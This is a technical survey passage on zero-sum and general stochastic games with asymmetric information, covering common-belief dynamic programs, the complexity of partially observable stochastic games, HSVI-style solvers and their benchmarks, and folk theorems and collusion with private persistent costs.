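Kartik and Nayyar (2019), in *Upper and Lower Values in Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, adapt the common-belief method to zero-sum games in which beliefs depend on strategies. They keep Nayyar and colleagues' assumption about how common and private information evolve, but drop strategy independence. Their player 1 minimises a cost, but the signs are reversed here so that player 1 still maximises.

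The belief update F depends on both players' prescriptions, which the fictitious players normally have to infer from the strategies they expect. Kartik and Nayyar instead consider an expanded game in which the fictitious players see all past prescriptions. They can then calculate the belief π without assuming anything about strategies, so π can serve as the state.

Let r(π, γ₁, γ₂) be player 1's expected payoff in the current period. Starting from zero after the last period, two separate programs work backward:

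V⁻_t(π) = max over γ₁, min over γ₂ of { r(π, γ₁, γ₂) + E[V⁻_{t+1}(F(π, γ₁, γ₂, Z))] },

V⁺_t(π) = min over γ₂, max over γ₁ of { r(π, γ₁, γ₂) + E[V⁺_{t+1}(F(π, γ₁, γ₂, Z))] }.

They give the lower and upper values of the expanded game. In that game, a player who changes a prescription also changes the belief, because the opponent sees the change. The method for private types had to exclude this effect because the opponent would not notice the change. As a result, no stage of the expanded game requires a fixed point between strategies and beliefs.

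The additional information does not widen the gap between the upper and lower values. Suppose player 2 uses a strategy from the original game, which ignores the record of prescriptions. The record is then useless to player 1, who could work out player 2's past prescriptions from that strategy and the common information. Player 2 can therefore hold player 1 to at least as low a payoff in the expanded game as in the original. The same argument applies to what player 1 can guarantee, so at the initial belief

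original lower value ≤ V⁻ ≤ V⁺ ≤ original upper value.

If the original game has a value, all four numbers are equal and solving either program gives that value. This holds for every two-player zero-sum game in the models of Ouyang and colleagues and of Vasal and colleagues, even when no belief-based equilibrium exists. Laraki and Sorin describe a similar device for general repeated games, in which having the players announce their strategies for each period does not change the value.

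Alice and Bob's game illustrates the method. Suppose Bob sees whether Alice keeps or switches the state. In the last period, the value is min(2q, 1 − q), where q is the belief that the new state is +1. If Alice keeps a state of +1 with probability r and switches a state of −1 with probability s, the first period's problem is to maximise

c(1 + r − s)/2 + min(r, (1 − s)/2) + min(s, (1 − r)/2).

For c between 0 and 1/3, the maximum is at r = s = 1/3 and equals the game's known value, 2/3 + c/2. The program does not give Bob an equilibrium strategy, though, because in the expanded game he would see any change in r or s and could respond to the new belief.

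If a player forgets, the original game may have no value. Suppose player 1 chooses left or right in each of two periods but forgets the first choice, and player 2 secretly chooses one side in the first period. Player 1 earns 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. With memory, player 1 could guarantee 1/2 on average by tossing a coin once and repeating the result. Without memory, player 1 can guarantee only 1/4, by tossing a coin each time, yet player 2 has no strategy that guarantees holding player 1 below 1/2. The programs here give exactly these two bounds.

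The example also limits a claim by Wiggers and colleagues that infinite-horizon games have a value if the players use finite-state controllers, which are strategies with finite memory. If the memory size is fixed in advance, a player may be unable to remember a coin toss, and the upper and lower values can differ.

### One player who knows everything

Kartik and Nayyar obtain stronger results when player 1 sees the state and knows everything that player 2 has observed and done. Player 2 receives noisy observations, and both players may influence the state. In most earlier models of this kind, player 2 learned only from player 1's actions.

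Player 2 has no private information in this game, so the belief update does not need player 2's prescription. Player 1 knows their own prescriptions and can calculate π in the real game too. The maximising rule from the program for V⁻ is therefore an equilibrium strategy for player 1 that uses only the current state and the common belief. Player 2 cannot use the corresponding rule from the other program because they would need to see player 1's prescriptions.

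The two programs have the same value at every belief. This value is the minimum of finitely many linear functions of π, like min(2q, 1 − q) in Bob's case. Each stage is therefore a convex optimisation problem, for which standard algorithms exist.

### Values that never settle

These programs find the value for any fixed number of periods. Whether the values converge as the game gets longer depends mainly on who influences the state:

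| Information and control | Do the values converge? | Is there a long-run value? |
|---|---|---|
| Both players see the state and all actions | Yes | Yes |
| One player sees a state that neither influences | Yes | Yes |
| Each player sees one of two independent states that neither influences | Yes | Not always |
| The players influence a state that at least one of them does not see | Not always | Not always |

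Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved the theorem in the first row. Mertens also conjectured that the values converge in every finite zero-sum repeated game, and that a player who knows everything the opponent knows can guarantee the limit. Ziliotto (2013), in *Zero-sum repeated games*, disproved both conjectures with a game that has seven states and no private information.

Play moves between two sides, one controlled by each player. Player 1 earns 1 per period on player 2's side and 0 on their own. Each player wants to leave the side they control, but a player who tries to leave at the wrong moment is stuck there forever. The risk of getting stuck depends on a hidden state. While a player waits, both players see a signal each period, which is good or bad with equal probability. On player 1's side, a run of n good signals reduces the risk to 2⁻ⁿ, and a bad signal brings it back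 to 1. On player 2's side, the risk falls only after every second good signal, by a factor of four. Player 1 can therefore choose any of the risks 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but player 2 can choose only 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on.

Discounting by a factor of 1 − λ is equivalent to ending the game with probability λ after each period and paying only the last period's payoff. Reaching a risk of r takes about 2/r periods, so each visit to a side has a probability of about

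r + 2λ/r

of being the last, either because the player gets stuck or because the game ends. Each player wants to make this probability as small as possible. The best risk is √(2λ), which gives 2√(2λ). A risk twice or half as large gives 2.5√(2λ).

If λ is 2⁻⁹, 2⁻¹³, 2⁻¹⁷ and so on, √(2λ) is a power of 1/4, so both players can choose the best risk. The game is then equally likely to end on either side, and the value approaches 1/2. If λ is 2⁻¹¹, 2⁻¹⁵, 2⁻¹⁹ and so on, only player 1 can choose the best risk, and the value approaches 2.5 ÷ (2 + 2.5) = 5/9. As the players become more patient, the value keeps moving between these two levels and has no limit. A long-run value would have to equal that limit, so it does not exist.

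In a second game, Ziliotto adds hidden states that spread the available risks further apart. If player 1 can reduce the risk only by factors of 2ʳ and player 2 only by factors of 4ʳ, the upper level becomes (2ʳ + 2⁻ʳ) ÷ (2ʳ + 2⁻ʳ + 2), or about 0.80 for r = 3. For large enough r, the values of the games with T equally weighted periods do not converge either as T grows. The discounted values also have no limit in a variant where player 2 sees the state and player 1 sees only the actions.

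## Algorithms and computational difficulty

Computer scientists usually call a game with private observations of the state a partially observable stochastic game (POSG). Backward induction specifies what to calculate in such a game, but the calculation must cover infinitely many beliefs, and storing a single belief about the players' histories can take a lot of memory. Complexity theory shows that much of this difficulty is unavoidable.

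### How hard the problem is

The problem is hard even for a single player who cannot fully observe the state. In 1987, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that solving a POMDP is PSPACE-complete when the number of periods is at most the number of states, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

A second player with private observations makes the problem harder, even if the two share a goal. Daniel Bernstein, Robert Givan, Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein proved that deciding whether a team of two players can reach a given expected payoff is NEXP-complete. NEXP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and the hardest of these, the NEXP-complete problems, provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. The best strategy for one player depends on the other's, so the team has to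 search over pairs of complete strategies. Over five periods, a player with two possible actions and two possible observations in each period has 2³¹, or about 2 billion, deterministic strategies.

In 2007, Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk studied the problem of deciding whether one team can secure a positive expected payoff against an opposing team. This problem is complete for NEXP^NP, a class that contains NEXP. A computer that guesses a good plan for one team must still check that no joint reply by the other team keeps the expected payoff from being positive.

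Games between two opponents without teammates are easier to solve. If the players have perfect recall and may randomise, one can write their zero-sum game as a linear program with a variable for each sequence of a player's own actions and observations. Solving this "sequence form" takes time polynomial in the size of the game tree, but the tree grows exponentially with the number of periods.

*Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) notes that the key questions over an infinite horizon are undecidable even for one player. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that no algorithm can always determine whether some strategy earns more than a given amount, with or without discounting. Discounting does make approximation possible. If each period's payoff lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.95, all periods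 after the 149th together add less than 0.01 to the total. But a game tree with 149 periods is far too large to write down, so a solver needs a more compact description of the game.

### When one player sees everything

The belief provides such a description in zero-sum games where one player sees the state and everything the other has observed and done. Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček (2017), in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, adapted heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), a method for POMDPs, into the main solver for these games and proved that it converges. Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2020), in *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, note that many security problems are zero-sum games. A defender who doesn't know what an attacker can see may want a strategy that works even if the attacker sees everything.

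Suppose a guard is looking for a thief in two rooms. In each period, the guard searches one room while the thief decides where to be in the next period. If the guard searches the room where the thief is now, the game ends and the guard earns 1. Each period of delay multiplies this payoff by 0.8. Let b be the guard's belief that the thief is in the left room.

By the argument from the previous section, each fixed strategy of the guard guarantees a payoff that is linear in b, so the value is convex in b. Horák and Bošanský (2016), in *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games*, proved that finitely many linear functions are enough for any finite horizon. In this game, two are enough even for the infinite horizon:

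V(b) = max(2/3 + b/3, 1 − b/3).

The first function is the payoff from searching the left room now and tossing a coin in every later period. The value is lowest at b = 1/2, where it equals 5/6, so the thief tosses a coin to choose the next room.

V is generally unknown, so the solver keeps a lower and an upper bound on it. The lower bound at each belief is the largest value among a set of linear functions α, each of which gives a payoff that the uninformed player can guarantee. The solver stores the upper bound as a set of beliefs, each paired with a number that V cannot exceed there. Because V is convex, weighted averages of these numbers give upper bounds at the beliefs in between.

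The solver then proceeds as follows.

1. Start a trial at the initial belief.
2. At the current belief b, solve the stage game twice, using each bound in turn as the value of continuing. Add a new linear function to the lower bound and a new point to the upper bound.
3. For each action and observation of the uninformed player, calculate the next belief and the gap between the bounds there. Move to the belief where the excess of this gap over the tolerated gap, multiplied by the probability of getting there, is largest.
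4. End the trial when no branch has a gap above the tolerance. Update the bounds again at each belief on the way back.
5. Start new trials until the gap at the initial belief is at most ε.

The tolerated gap after t periods is roughly ε/δᵗ, where δ is the discount factor, because later errors count for less. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.95, the tolerated gap after 20 periods is about 0.028.

Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2019), in *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, give the linear program for the lower bound. Let y(x, a₂) be the joint probability that the state is x and the informed player takes action a₂. The informed player chooses y to minimise v, subject to

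Σ_{a₂} y(x, a₂) = b(x) for every state x,

v ≥ Σ_{x,a₂} y(x, a₂) u(x, a₁, a₂) + δ Σₒ w(a₁, o) for every action a₁,

w(a₁, o) ≥ Σ_{x′} α(x′) Σ_{x,a₂} y(x, a₂) P(o, x′ | x, a₁, a₂) for every a₁, observation o and stored function α,

where no y(x, a₂) is negative. The inner sum in the last line is the next belief in state x′, multiplied by the probability of observing o. Leaving out the usual division by that probability keeps every constraint linear. The belief update depends on the informed player's strategy, but that strategy is itself a variable in the program, so the solver doesn't have to guess it first.

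In the guard's game, suppose the bounds start at 0 and 1 and the belief is 1/2. The guard catches the thief half the time, and otherwise the game continues with a discount of 0.8. One update moves the bounds to 0.5 and 0.9, and a second moves them to 0.7 and 0.86. As long as the thief keeps tossing a coin, each update multiplies the gap by 0.4, so six updates bring it below 0.01.

Most games have many more beliefs to visit, and the informed player's randomisation can lead to infinitely many of them. The proof of convergence uses the continuity of the value. A small gap at one belief implies a nearly as small gap throughout a neighbourhood of that belief, and finitely many such neighbourhoods cover all beliefs. The tolerance must be slightly stricter than ε/δᵗ because the gap can vary within a neighbourhood.

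The number of states can still be too large. In the 2019 paper's test game, an attacker spreads through a computer network toward a target, while a defender places a decoy (honeypot) on one connection at a time. The state is the set of infected machines, so a network of 17 machines has up to 32,769 states. Horák and colleagues replace the belief over states with the probability that each machine is infected. These probabilities don't show which machines are infected together, so the program lets the attacker choose any belief consistent with them. This can only lower the defender's payoff, so the result is a lower bound.

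The original solver ran out of memory on half of the networks with 11 machines, which have at most 513 states. The compact version solved networks of 17 machines with less than 1 gigabyte of memory. On networks of 5 to 10 machines, where comparison with the original solver was possible, the defender did at most about 1 percent worse with the compact version.

In *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Public Observations*, Horák and Bosanský let both players be unsure of the state, provided each can reconstruct the other's belief. They closely approximate the value of games with hundreds of states. *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Shortest-Path Games* drops discounting for games in which each move adds to the uninformed player's loss until that player reaches a target. Its algorithm solves a series of versions of the game with limited depth.

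### Seeing through a neural network

The same search can handle a player who sees a continuous world only through a neural network. In one example from Yan and colleagues, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing. A network takes two successive positions of a pedestrian and classifies the pedestrian as unlikely, likely or very likely to cross. The car knows its own speed and this classification. Treating the pedestrian as a fully informed opponent gives a worst-case analysis of the car's decisions.

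The network uses rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The network is linear for any fixed pattern of positive and negative inputs to these units, so it divides the space of positions into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with a constant classification. A regular grid would not line up with these irregular boundaries, so Yan and colleagues calculate the regions from the network. They store functions α that are constant within each region, splitting regions further where the dynamics require it. They assume that payoffs and transitions are regular enough for such a division to exist.

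If the game has a value, the solver stops after finitely many steps with a gap of at most ε, but a game with a continuum of states may not have one. The implementation represents a belief by a set of weighted sample points, and a good approximation may need many of them.

In a second example, a pursuer uses a network to tell which of nine grid cells it is in. Yan and colleagues trained an accurate network and a coarse one. With the coarse network, the pursuer repeatedly mistook its location and chose the wrong moves, and the evader's optimal strategy exploited these errors.

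### Private observations on both sides

When both players have private observations, neither knows the other's belief, and a distribution over states no longer summarises the game. Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues (2022), in *HSVI Can Solve Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, instead use the *occupancy state* σ, the joint distribution of the two players' histories. Wiggers and colleagues had described its concave and convex structure. Neither player can observe σ, because it depends on both players' past strategies, but a solver can calculate it for any strategies it evaluates.

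Wiggers and colleagues assumed that past strategies were public. Delage and colleagues show that the values satisfy a backward equation even without this assumption:

V_t(σ) = max over γ₁, min over γ₂ of { r(σ, γ₁, γ₂) + δ V_{t+1}(σ′) },

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the players' prescriptions and σ′ is the next occupancy state, which follows from them with certainty.

The equation gives the value, but combining the best choices from separate periods may give a bad strategy. Suppose player 1 chooses heads or tails, and then player 2 chooses without seeing that choice. Player 1 wins if the choices match. If player 1 chooses by tossing a fair coin, heads is as good a choice as any for player 2 in the second period. But always choosing heads is a bad strategy for the whole game, because player 1 could then win by choosing heads too.

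Delage and colleagues avoid such mistakes by storing complete strategies for the remaining periods along with the bounds. For each stored strategy of player 2, the solver keeps an upper bound on what player 1 can earn against it from each of player 1's histories. A linear program then finds the best mixture of the stored strategies. In the coin game, the best mixture weights heads and tails equally. Player 2 can play this mixture, and the upper bound limits what player 1 can earn against it.

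As before, the solver follows trials, with each player choosing optimistically, and updates both bounds. The proof of convergence rests on how quickly V can change. If two occupancy states differ by a total of d in their probabilities, then without discounting their values differ by at most

(number of remaining periods) × (highest payoff − lowest payoff) × d/2.

Delage and colleagues prove that the solver stops after finitely many trials by covering the space of occupancy states with finitely many small balls. Once the gap at the centre of a ball is small enough, the gap is within the tolerance throughout the ball, and no later trial needs to continue after reaching that ball. The two strategies the solver returns form an ε-equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. The number of balls can be enormous, so the solver may still take too long to be practical.

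The experiments compare the solver with the sequence-form linear program and with CFR+, a fast version of counterfactual regret minimisation. CFR+ repeatedly traverses the game tree and records, at every private history, how much more each action would have earned than the current strategy. It then favours the actions that would have earned more, and the average of its strategies approaches an equilibrium. The table gives the time taken to reduce the gap to 1 percent of its largest possible value, or the gap that remained after one hour. The broadcast-channel game (MABC) and the recycling-robot game were originally team problems, which Delage and colleagues turned into contests by making player 2 minimise the payoff.

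| Game | States | Actions per player | Observations per player | Periods | HSVI | Sequence form | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 3 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 6 | 8 minutes | 2 seconds | 1 minute |
| MABC | 4 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 4 | 4.4% | 3 seconds | 47 minutes |
| Adversarial tiger | 2 | 3 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 4 | 2.6% | 8 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Competitive tiger | 2 | 4 and 4 | 3 and 3 | 4 | 4.8% | 14 minutes | No result |
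| Recycling robot | 4 | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 | 4 | 4.9% | 13 seconds | 1.5% |
| Recycling robot | 4 | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 | 5 | 10.7% | No result | No result |

HSVI was slower than the sequence form whenever the sequence form finished. It was useful mainly when the game tree became too large for the other methods, and even then the remaining gap could be wide. In competitive tiger with five periods, where each player has 20,736 possible histories by the last decision, the gap was still 53 percent.

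### Planning with fewer comparisons

*ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues, November 2025) changes how the solver represents strategies and values. It gives each player an *occupancy set*, which contains every occupancy state consistent with that player's own past prescriptions. A player can work out this set without knowing the opponent's strategy. The player then chooses the prescriptions with the best worst-case result over the set, so the strategy is safe without the record of earlier strategies that Delage and colleagues needed.

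The values at occupancy states also take a simpler form. For each stored plan of player 1, the solver finds player 2's most damaging reply at each of player 2's histories and averages the results. The value estimate is the highest average over all stored plans. The solver then finds player 1's best prescription with one linear program, whose size grows polynomially with the number of stored functions and histories.

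Instead of following the largest gap between two bounds, the method samples many occupancy states and updates the values at all of them, a technique called point-based value iteration. Its guarantee concerns *exploitability*, the amount by which a strategy's payoff against a best reply falls short of the value. Let m be the largest absolute payoff in a period, and let d be the greatest distance from any reachable distribution over states and player 1's histories, given player 2's history, to the nearest sampled one. Then exploitability over T periods is at most

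4md [1 + Tδ^{T+1} − (T + 1)δ^T] ÷ (1 − δ)².

As δ approaches 1, this bound tends to 2mdT(T + 1). With ten periods and m = 1, guaranteeing an exploitability of at most 0.1 requires d below 0.0005, and therefore a very dense sample. The faster versions of the method discard stored functions and samples, and doing both can invalidate the guarantee.

In tests with a two-hour limit, the best version solved competitive tiger over five periods with an exploitability that rounds to 0.00. HSVI ran out of time on this game and CFR+ ran out of memory. At ten periods, Escudie and colleagues could estimate values but not measure exploitability within their computational limits. Results were poor in some pursuit games with only four periods, where exploitability ranged from 0 to 95 depending on the game and version.

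Solving the large linear program was still the most computationally demanding step. Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs*, split it into two smaller kinds of program. The solver first chooses player 1's prescription and then player 2's reply to it, although the players still move at the same time in the game. This does not change the value, because the equation for V_t already maximises over γ₁ before minimising over γ₂. The split made the solver up to 27 times faster, but slowed it on some short games. In the paper's results for competitive tiger, the split version was sometimes more exploitable than the original, for example 0.08 against 0.06 at seven periods, although the paper says it never was.

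*Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, October 2026) presents a method that keeps only one current strategy for each player. The solver calculates what each strategy would earn against a best reply and uses this as the continuation value when it searches for a better prescription. It then mixes the new prescription into the old strategy, with some random exploration. It updates the strategies only at the occupancy states they currently produce. The proof of convergence assumes accurate local improvements, sufficient exploration and suitably shrinking steps.

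The table gives running times in seconds, followed by exploitability. The first two columns of results come from the paper on the split method, and the last two from the October paper.

| Game and periods | 2025 method | Split method | Conservative iteration | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial tiger, 10 | 7,648; 0.05 | 287; 0.02 | 824; 0.24 | 3,901; 0.30 |
| Recycling robot, 10 | 23,798; 0.05 | 1,616; 0.00 | 505; 0.07 | 1,249; 0.15 |
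| MABC, 10 | Out of time | 1,377; 0.05 | 100; 0.01 | 380; 0.02 |
| MABC, 100 | Not tested | Not tested | 1,920; 0.03 | 10,042; 0.20 |
| Recycling robot, 100 | Not tested | Not tested | 4,180; 0.68 | 13,087; 2.00 |

The two papers' results can be compared only roughly. For the 2025 method on adversarial tiger, the October paper reports 956 seconds and an exploitability of 0.18, which is much faster but less accurate than in the table. It doesn't test the split method. Its times for CFR+ include separate calculations of exploitability, while conservative iteration obtains an estimate as it runs. Conservative iteration handles much longer games than before, but an exploitability of 0.68 is large relative to the recycling-robot game's estimated value of 4.9. Escudie and colleagues acknowledge that convergence can be slow and that the linear programs may require too much computation in larger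 games.

### Learning from samples

All these solvers are given the transition probabilities, which a learner has to estimate by playing the game. In 2022, Qinghua Liu, Csaba Szepesvári and Chi Jin showed that a polynomial number of samples can be enough to learn an approximate equilibrium if the observations reveal enough about the state, but their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

Xiangyu Liu and Kaiqing Zhang showed in 2023 that sharing information can also make the calculations manageable. They assume that the common belief does not depend on strategies, as under one-step delayed sharing, and that private information takes a limited number of values. They also require observations to distinguish between beliefs. If two beliefs about the state differ by a total of d, the distributions of the players' joint observation must differ by at least κd, for some fixed κ above zero.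 For example, a sensor that identifies one of two states with probability 0.8 has κ = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Under this condition, old observations gradually lose their influence on the common belief, so the players can estimate it from the last L periods of common information, where L grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. The learner uses these short records to estimate a model and then solves it backward. The running time and number of samples are quasi-polynomial, growing like n^(log n) rather than 2ⁿ. The resulting strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium if the game is zero-sum or the players share a goal.

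In other games, the method finds an approximate correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, players receive recommended actions from a mediator or a random signal, and no player gains by ignoring the recommendations. Finding such an equilibrium in each stage is much easier than finding a Nash equilibrium, but the players need a common source of randomness.

### Games that are not zero-sum

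Solvers that narrow the gap between an upper and a lower bound need a game with a single value, which games that are not zero-sum generally lack. Finding a Nash equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-complete even with two players and one period, so a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large class of fixed-point problems quickly.

In 2004, Eric Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein proposed a general method for games with finite horizons. It builds longer deterministic strategies from shorter ones and discards any that could never be useful, whatever the state and the other players' strategies. The remaining strategies define an ordinary one-period game. Horák and Bošanský point out that in some games no strategies can be discarded. For example, suppose a pursuer and an evader can each move to any of three rooms in every period. The pursuer should choose a room at random every time, which gives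 equal weight to all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of moves over ten periods. The solver for one-sided zero-sum games represents the same behaviour with a single linear function.

The common-belief methods and linear-Gaussian calculations from earlier sections avoid listing complete strategies, but a stage may have no solution when actions signal private information. Konicki and colleagues instead compute a perfect Bayesian equilibrium directly for games small enough to write out as a tree.

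## Infinite-horizon games with patient players

Most of the methods so far tie each player's action to the common belief, so they miss equilibria in which players reward or punish past behavior. Those equilibria can matter a great deal in games without a last period. For example, two firms that compete on price every month may both keep prices high because each expects a price war if it undercuts the other.

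Economists study such threats by letting the discount factor δ approach 1, so that the players care almost as much about the distant future as about today. They usually measure player i's payoff as the average

(1 − δ) Σₜ δᵗ⁻¹ uᵢ(t),

where uᵢ(t) is the payoff in period t. Their main results are folk theorems. In the standard form, patient players can reach in equilibrium any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than the others could hold that player to. Prajit Dutta and later authors proved folk theorems for stochastic games in which everyone sees the state. When types are private, the players also need a reason to be honest about them.

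### Lies that no single period reveals

Escobar and Toikka (2013), in *Efficiency in Games with Markovian Private Information*, use an example of two firms that sell to one buyer per period to explain the problem. In one numerical version of their example, firm 1's cost is 1 or 3, firm 2's is 2 or 4, and the buyer pays at most 10. Each cost stays the same from one period to the next with probability 0.9, independently of the other firm's. The firms announce their costs at the same time and then set prices. Their total profit would be highest if the firm with the lower cost always sold at a price of 10. Firm 2 would then sell only when the costs are 3 and 2, which happens a quarter of the time. On average, firm 1 would earn 6.25 per period and firm 2 would earn 2.

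A firm that announces a false cost is never caught in that period, because either cost is always possible. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein proposed giving each player a budget of reports. Over 1,000 periods, firm 2 could report a cost of 2 only 500 times. Budgets work if nature draws new costs independently every period, but they fail if costs persist. Suppose firm 2 reports a cost of 2 exactly when firm 1 reported 3 in the previous period. Firm 2 stays within its budget, but it now reports the low cost mostly when firm 1's cost is high:

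| Firm 1's report | Firm 2's report | Frequency if both are honest | Frequency if firm 2 deviates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25% | 5% |
| 1 | 4 | 25% | 45% |
| 3 | 2 | 25% | 45% |
| 3 | 4 | 25% | 5% |

Firm 2 sells only in the third case, so the share of periods in which it sells rises from 25 to 45 percent. Its average profit rises from 2 to 3.15, while firm 1's falls from 6.25 to 4.85.

### A statistical test of honesty

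Escobar and Toikka replace the budgets with a test of how the reports change over time. They first suppose that a mechanism sets the prices and the firms only send reports. For each firm, the mechanism sorts the periods by both firms' previous reports and the other firm's current report. Within each group, the frequencies of the firm's own reports must be close to the true transition probabilities. The permitted error shrinks as the group grows. If a firm fails, the mechanism replaces all its later reports with random draws from the true cost process.

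In the example, when firm 1 reports 3 after the firms had reported 3 and 4, an honest firm 2 would report 2 about 10 percent of the time, whereas the deviating firm always reports 2.

An honest firm passes the test with high probability whatever the other firm does. The firms report simultaneously, so firm 2 cannot foresee the random part of firm 1's new cost. An honest firm 1 would fail a simpler test of whether the two firms' reports are independent, because firm 2's deviation makes them dependent.

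With three or more firms, the test must use the other firms' current reports to detect joint deviations. Suppose each firm's cost is high or low with equal probability, independently over time, but firms 1 and 2 both repeat the pattern high, high, low, low. After any set of previous reports, each firm reports a high cost half the time, as it should. But the two firms' reports always match, when they should match only half the time.

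The test makes it possible to approximate equilibrium profits without calculating the firms' strategies or beliefs. A firm can earn nearly its target profit of 6.25 or 2 by reporting honestly, because it then passes the test and the reports it faces have nearly the same distribution as honest ones. Each firm must therefore earn at least about that much in any equilibrium. The targets are efficient, meaning that neither firm can earn more unless the other earns less, so neither can earn much more than its target. The argument requires private values, meaning that each player's payoff depends on everyone's actions but only on that player's own type. Otherwise a lie by firm 2 could hurt firm 1 even if the reports had the right frequencies.

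To turn the mechanism into an equilibrium of the original game, the players run the test in long blocks of periods and choose the actions that the mechanism would choose. Everyone sees the actions, so any departure is obvious. If firm 1 charges the wrong price, firm 2 sets a price of 1 for a while, so firm 1 gains nothing by deviating. Firm 2 loses money during this phase, so it later receives a larger share of sales at the price of 10 to compensate.

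### What patient players can achieve

The theorem covers games with finitely many types and actions. Types must evolve independently across players and of their actions, and every combination of types must be reachable from every other. Actions are public, and in each period the players can exchange messages and observe a public random signal before acting. Let qᵢ(xᵢ) be the long-run frequency of player i's type xᵢ, and define

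mᵢ = min over a₋ᵢ of Σ qᵢ(xᵢ) · max over aᵢ of uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, xᵢ).

The payoff mᵢ is roughly what a patient player i earns when the others always play the most damaging fixed actions and player i responds to them with full knowledge of xᵢ. For any efficient payoffs that give each player i more than mᵢ, and any ε > 0, if δ is close enough to 1, there is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which the players' expected future payoffs always stay within ε of those payoffs. With more than two players, it must also be possible to punish one player without punishing the rest, a condition that almost all games meet.

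In the pricing game, mᵢ is zero, which is also the payoff a firm can guarantee itself, so the theorem covers every efficient division in which both firms make a profit. In other games, mᵢ is higher than the payoff a player can guarantee. In the guessing game from the section on one informed player, mᵢ equals 1/2, because an opponent who always names the same number lets the informed player win whenever the state matches it. With persistence 2/3, however, an opponent who learns from the informed player's actions can hold that player to 0.4. The theorem does not cover equilibria that give the player between 0.4 and 0.5.

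The theorem also holds the persistence of types fixed as δ approaches 1. If types never change, a result by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite implies that equilibrium payoffs in some games stay well below the efficient level no matter how patient the players are.

*Truthful Equilibria in Dynamic Bayesian Games* (Hörner, Takahashi and Vieille, 2015) allows much more general games. Players may see one another's actions imperfectly and influence how types evolve, their types may be correlated, and one player's type may affect another's payoff. The paper reduces the dynamic game to one-period Bayesian games in which players can pay one another, and uses these to describe the payoffs players can reach, as δ approaches 1, in equilibria where they report their types truthfully.

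Promises about the future take the place of money. Suppose a player earns u today and expects an average of v afterwards. Raising that future average by (1 − δ)x/δ changes the total to

(1 − δ)u + δ[v + (1 − δ)x/δ] = (1 − δ)(u + x) + δv,

exactly as if the player had received x today. At δ = 0.99, a payment of 1 requires a change of only about 0.01 in the future average, so patient players can make large payments with small adjustments.

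In general, truthful equilibria give only some of the payoffs that patient players can reach. If types are independent and values are private, considering only truthful equilibria loses nothing except in punishments. When players may withhold their information while punishing someone, a folk theorem holds. It covers more than the efficient payoffs that Escobar and Toikka focus on.

### Collusion with private costs

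In *Collusion With Persistent Cost Shocks*, Athey and Bagwell (2008) study price-fixing between firms whose costs are private and persistent. Buyers purchase a fixed quantity if the price is at most r. The firms see one another's prices, can announce their costs, and can share the market unequally.

A working draft, *Collusion with Persistent Cost Shocks* (Athey and Bagwell, 2004), distinguishes two ways of cheating. A firm that undercuts the agreed price does something no honest firm would do, so the others can respond with the harshest punishment available. The others cannot distinguish a high-cost firm that pretends to have a low cost from an honest low-cost firm, so any penalty for claiming a low cost also falls on honest firms, and the cartel bears it in equilibrium.

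If costs never change, these penalties can be so expensive that the firms do better to ignore their costs, all charge r and share the market equally. Let M(x) be the share that a firm with cost x expects, F the distribution function of costs and f its density. Honesty requires that M never rise with x, and implies that the average profit per period is

(profit of a firm with the highest cost) + E[M(x) F(x)/f(x)].

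The second term arises because a low-cost firm could imitate a costlier one and keep the difference in cost. If F/f rises with x, as it does for many common distributions, the second term is largest when M is constant. The first term is also largest then, because the costliest firm gets the largest share consistent with honest reporting, at the highest possible price.

For example, suppose two firms have costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and r = 1.2. If the cheaper firm always served the market, M(x) would be 1 − x and the costliest firm would earn nothing. Each firm would expect to earn 1/6, or about 0.17, per period. If both always charge 1.2 and share the market, each expects 0.35. Efficient production lowers the average cost from 1/2 to 1/3, but the low prices needed to keep the firms truthful about their costs reduce profits by more than this saving.

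The result depends partly on the assumption that buyers don't react to the price. *Supplement to “Collusion with Persistent Cost Shocks”* (Athey and Bagwell, 2008) shows that if demand falls as the price rises, a single fixed price is not always best, but it is still best when demand reacts weakly enough.

To deter undercutting, the firms can threaten a price war that ends at a random time, after which they return to r. Their prices during the war do not depend on their costs, so no firm has to update its beliefs. In an example from the draft, two firms have costs of 1 or 2, each cost persists with probability 0.9, and r = 2.2. The threat works if δ is at least 0.754. With permanent costs, this threshold rises to 0.857, because a price war hurts a firm less if its costs will always be low.

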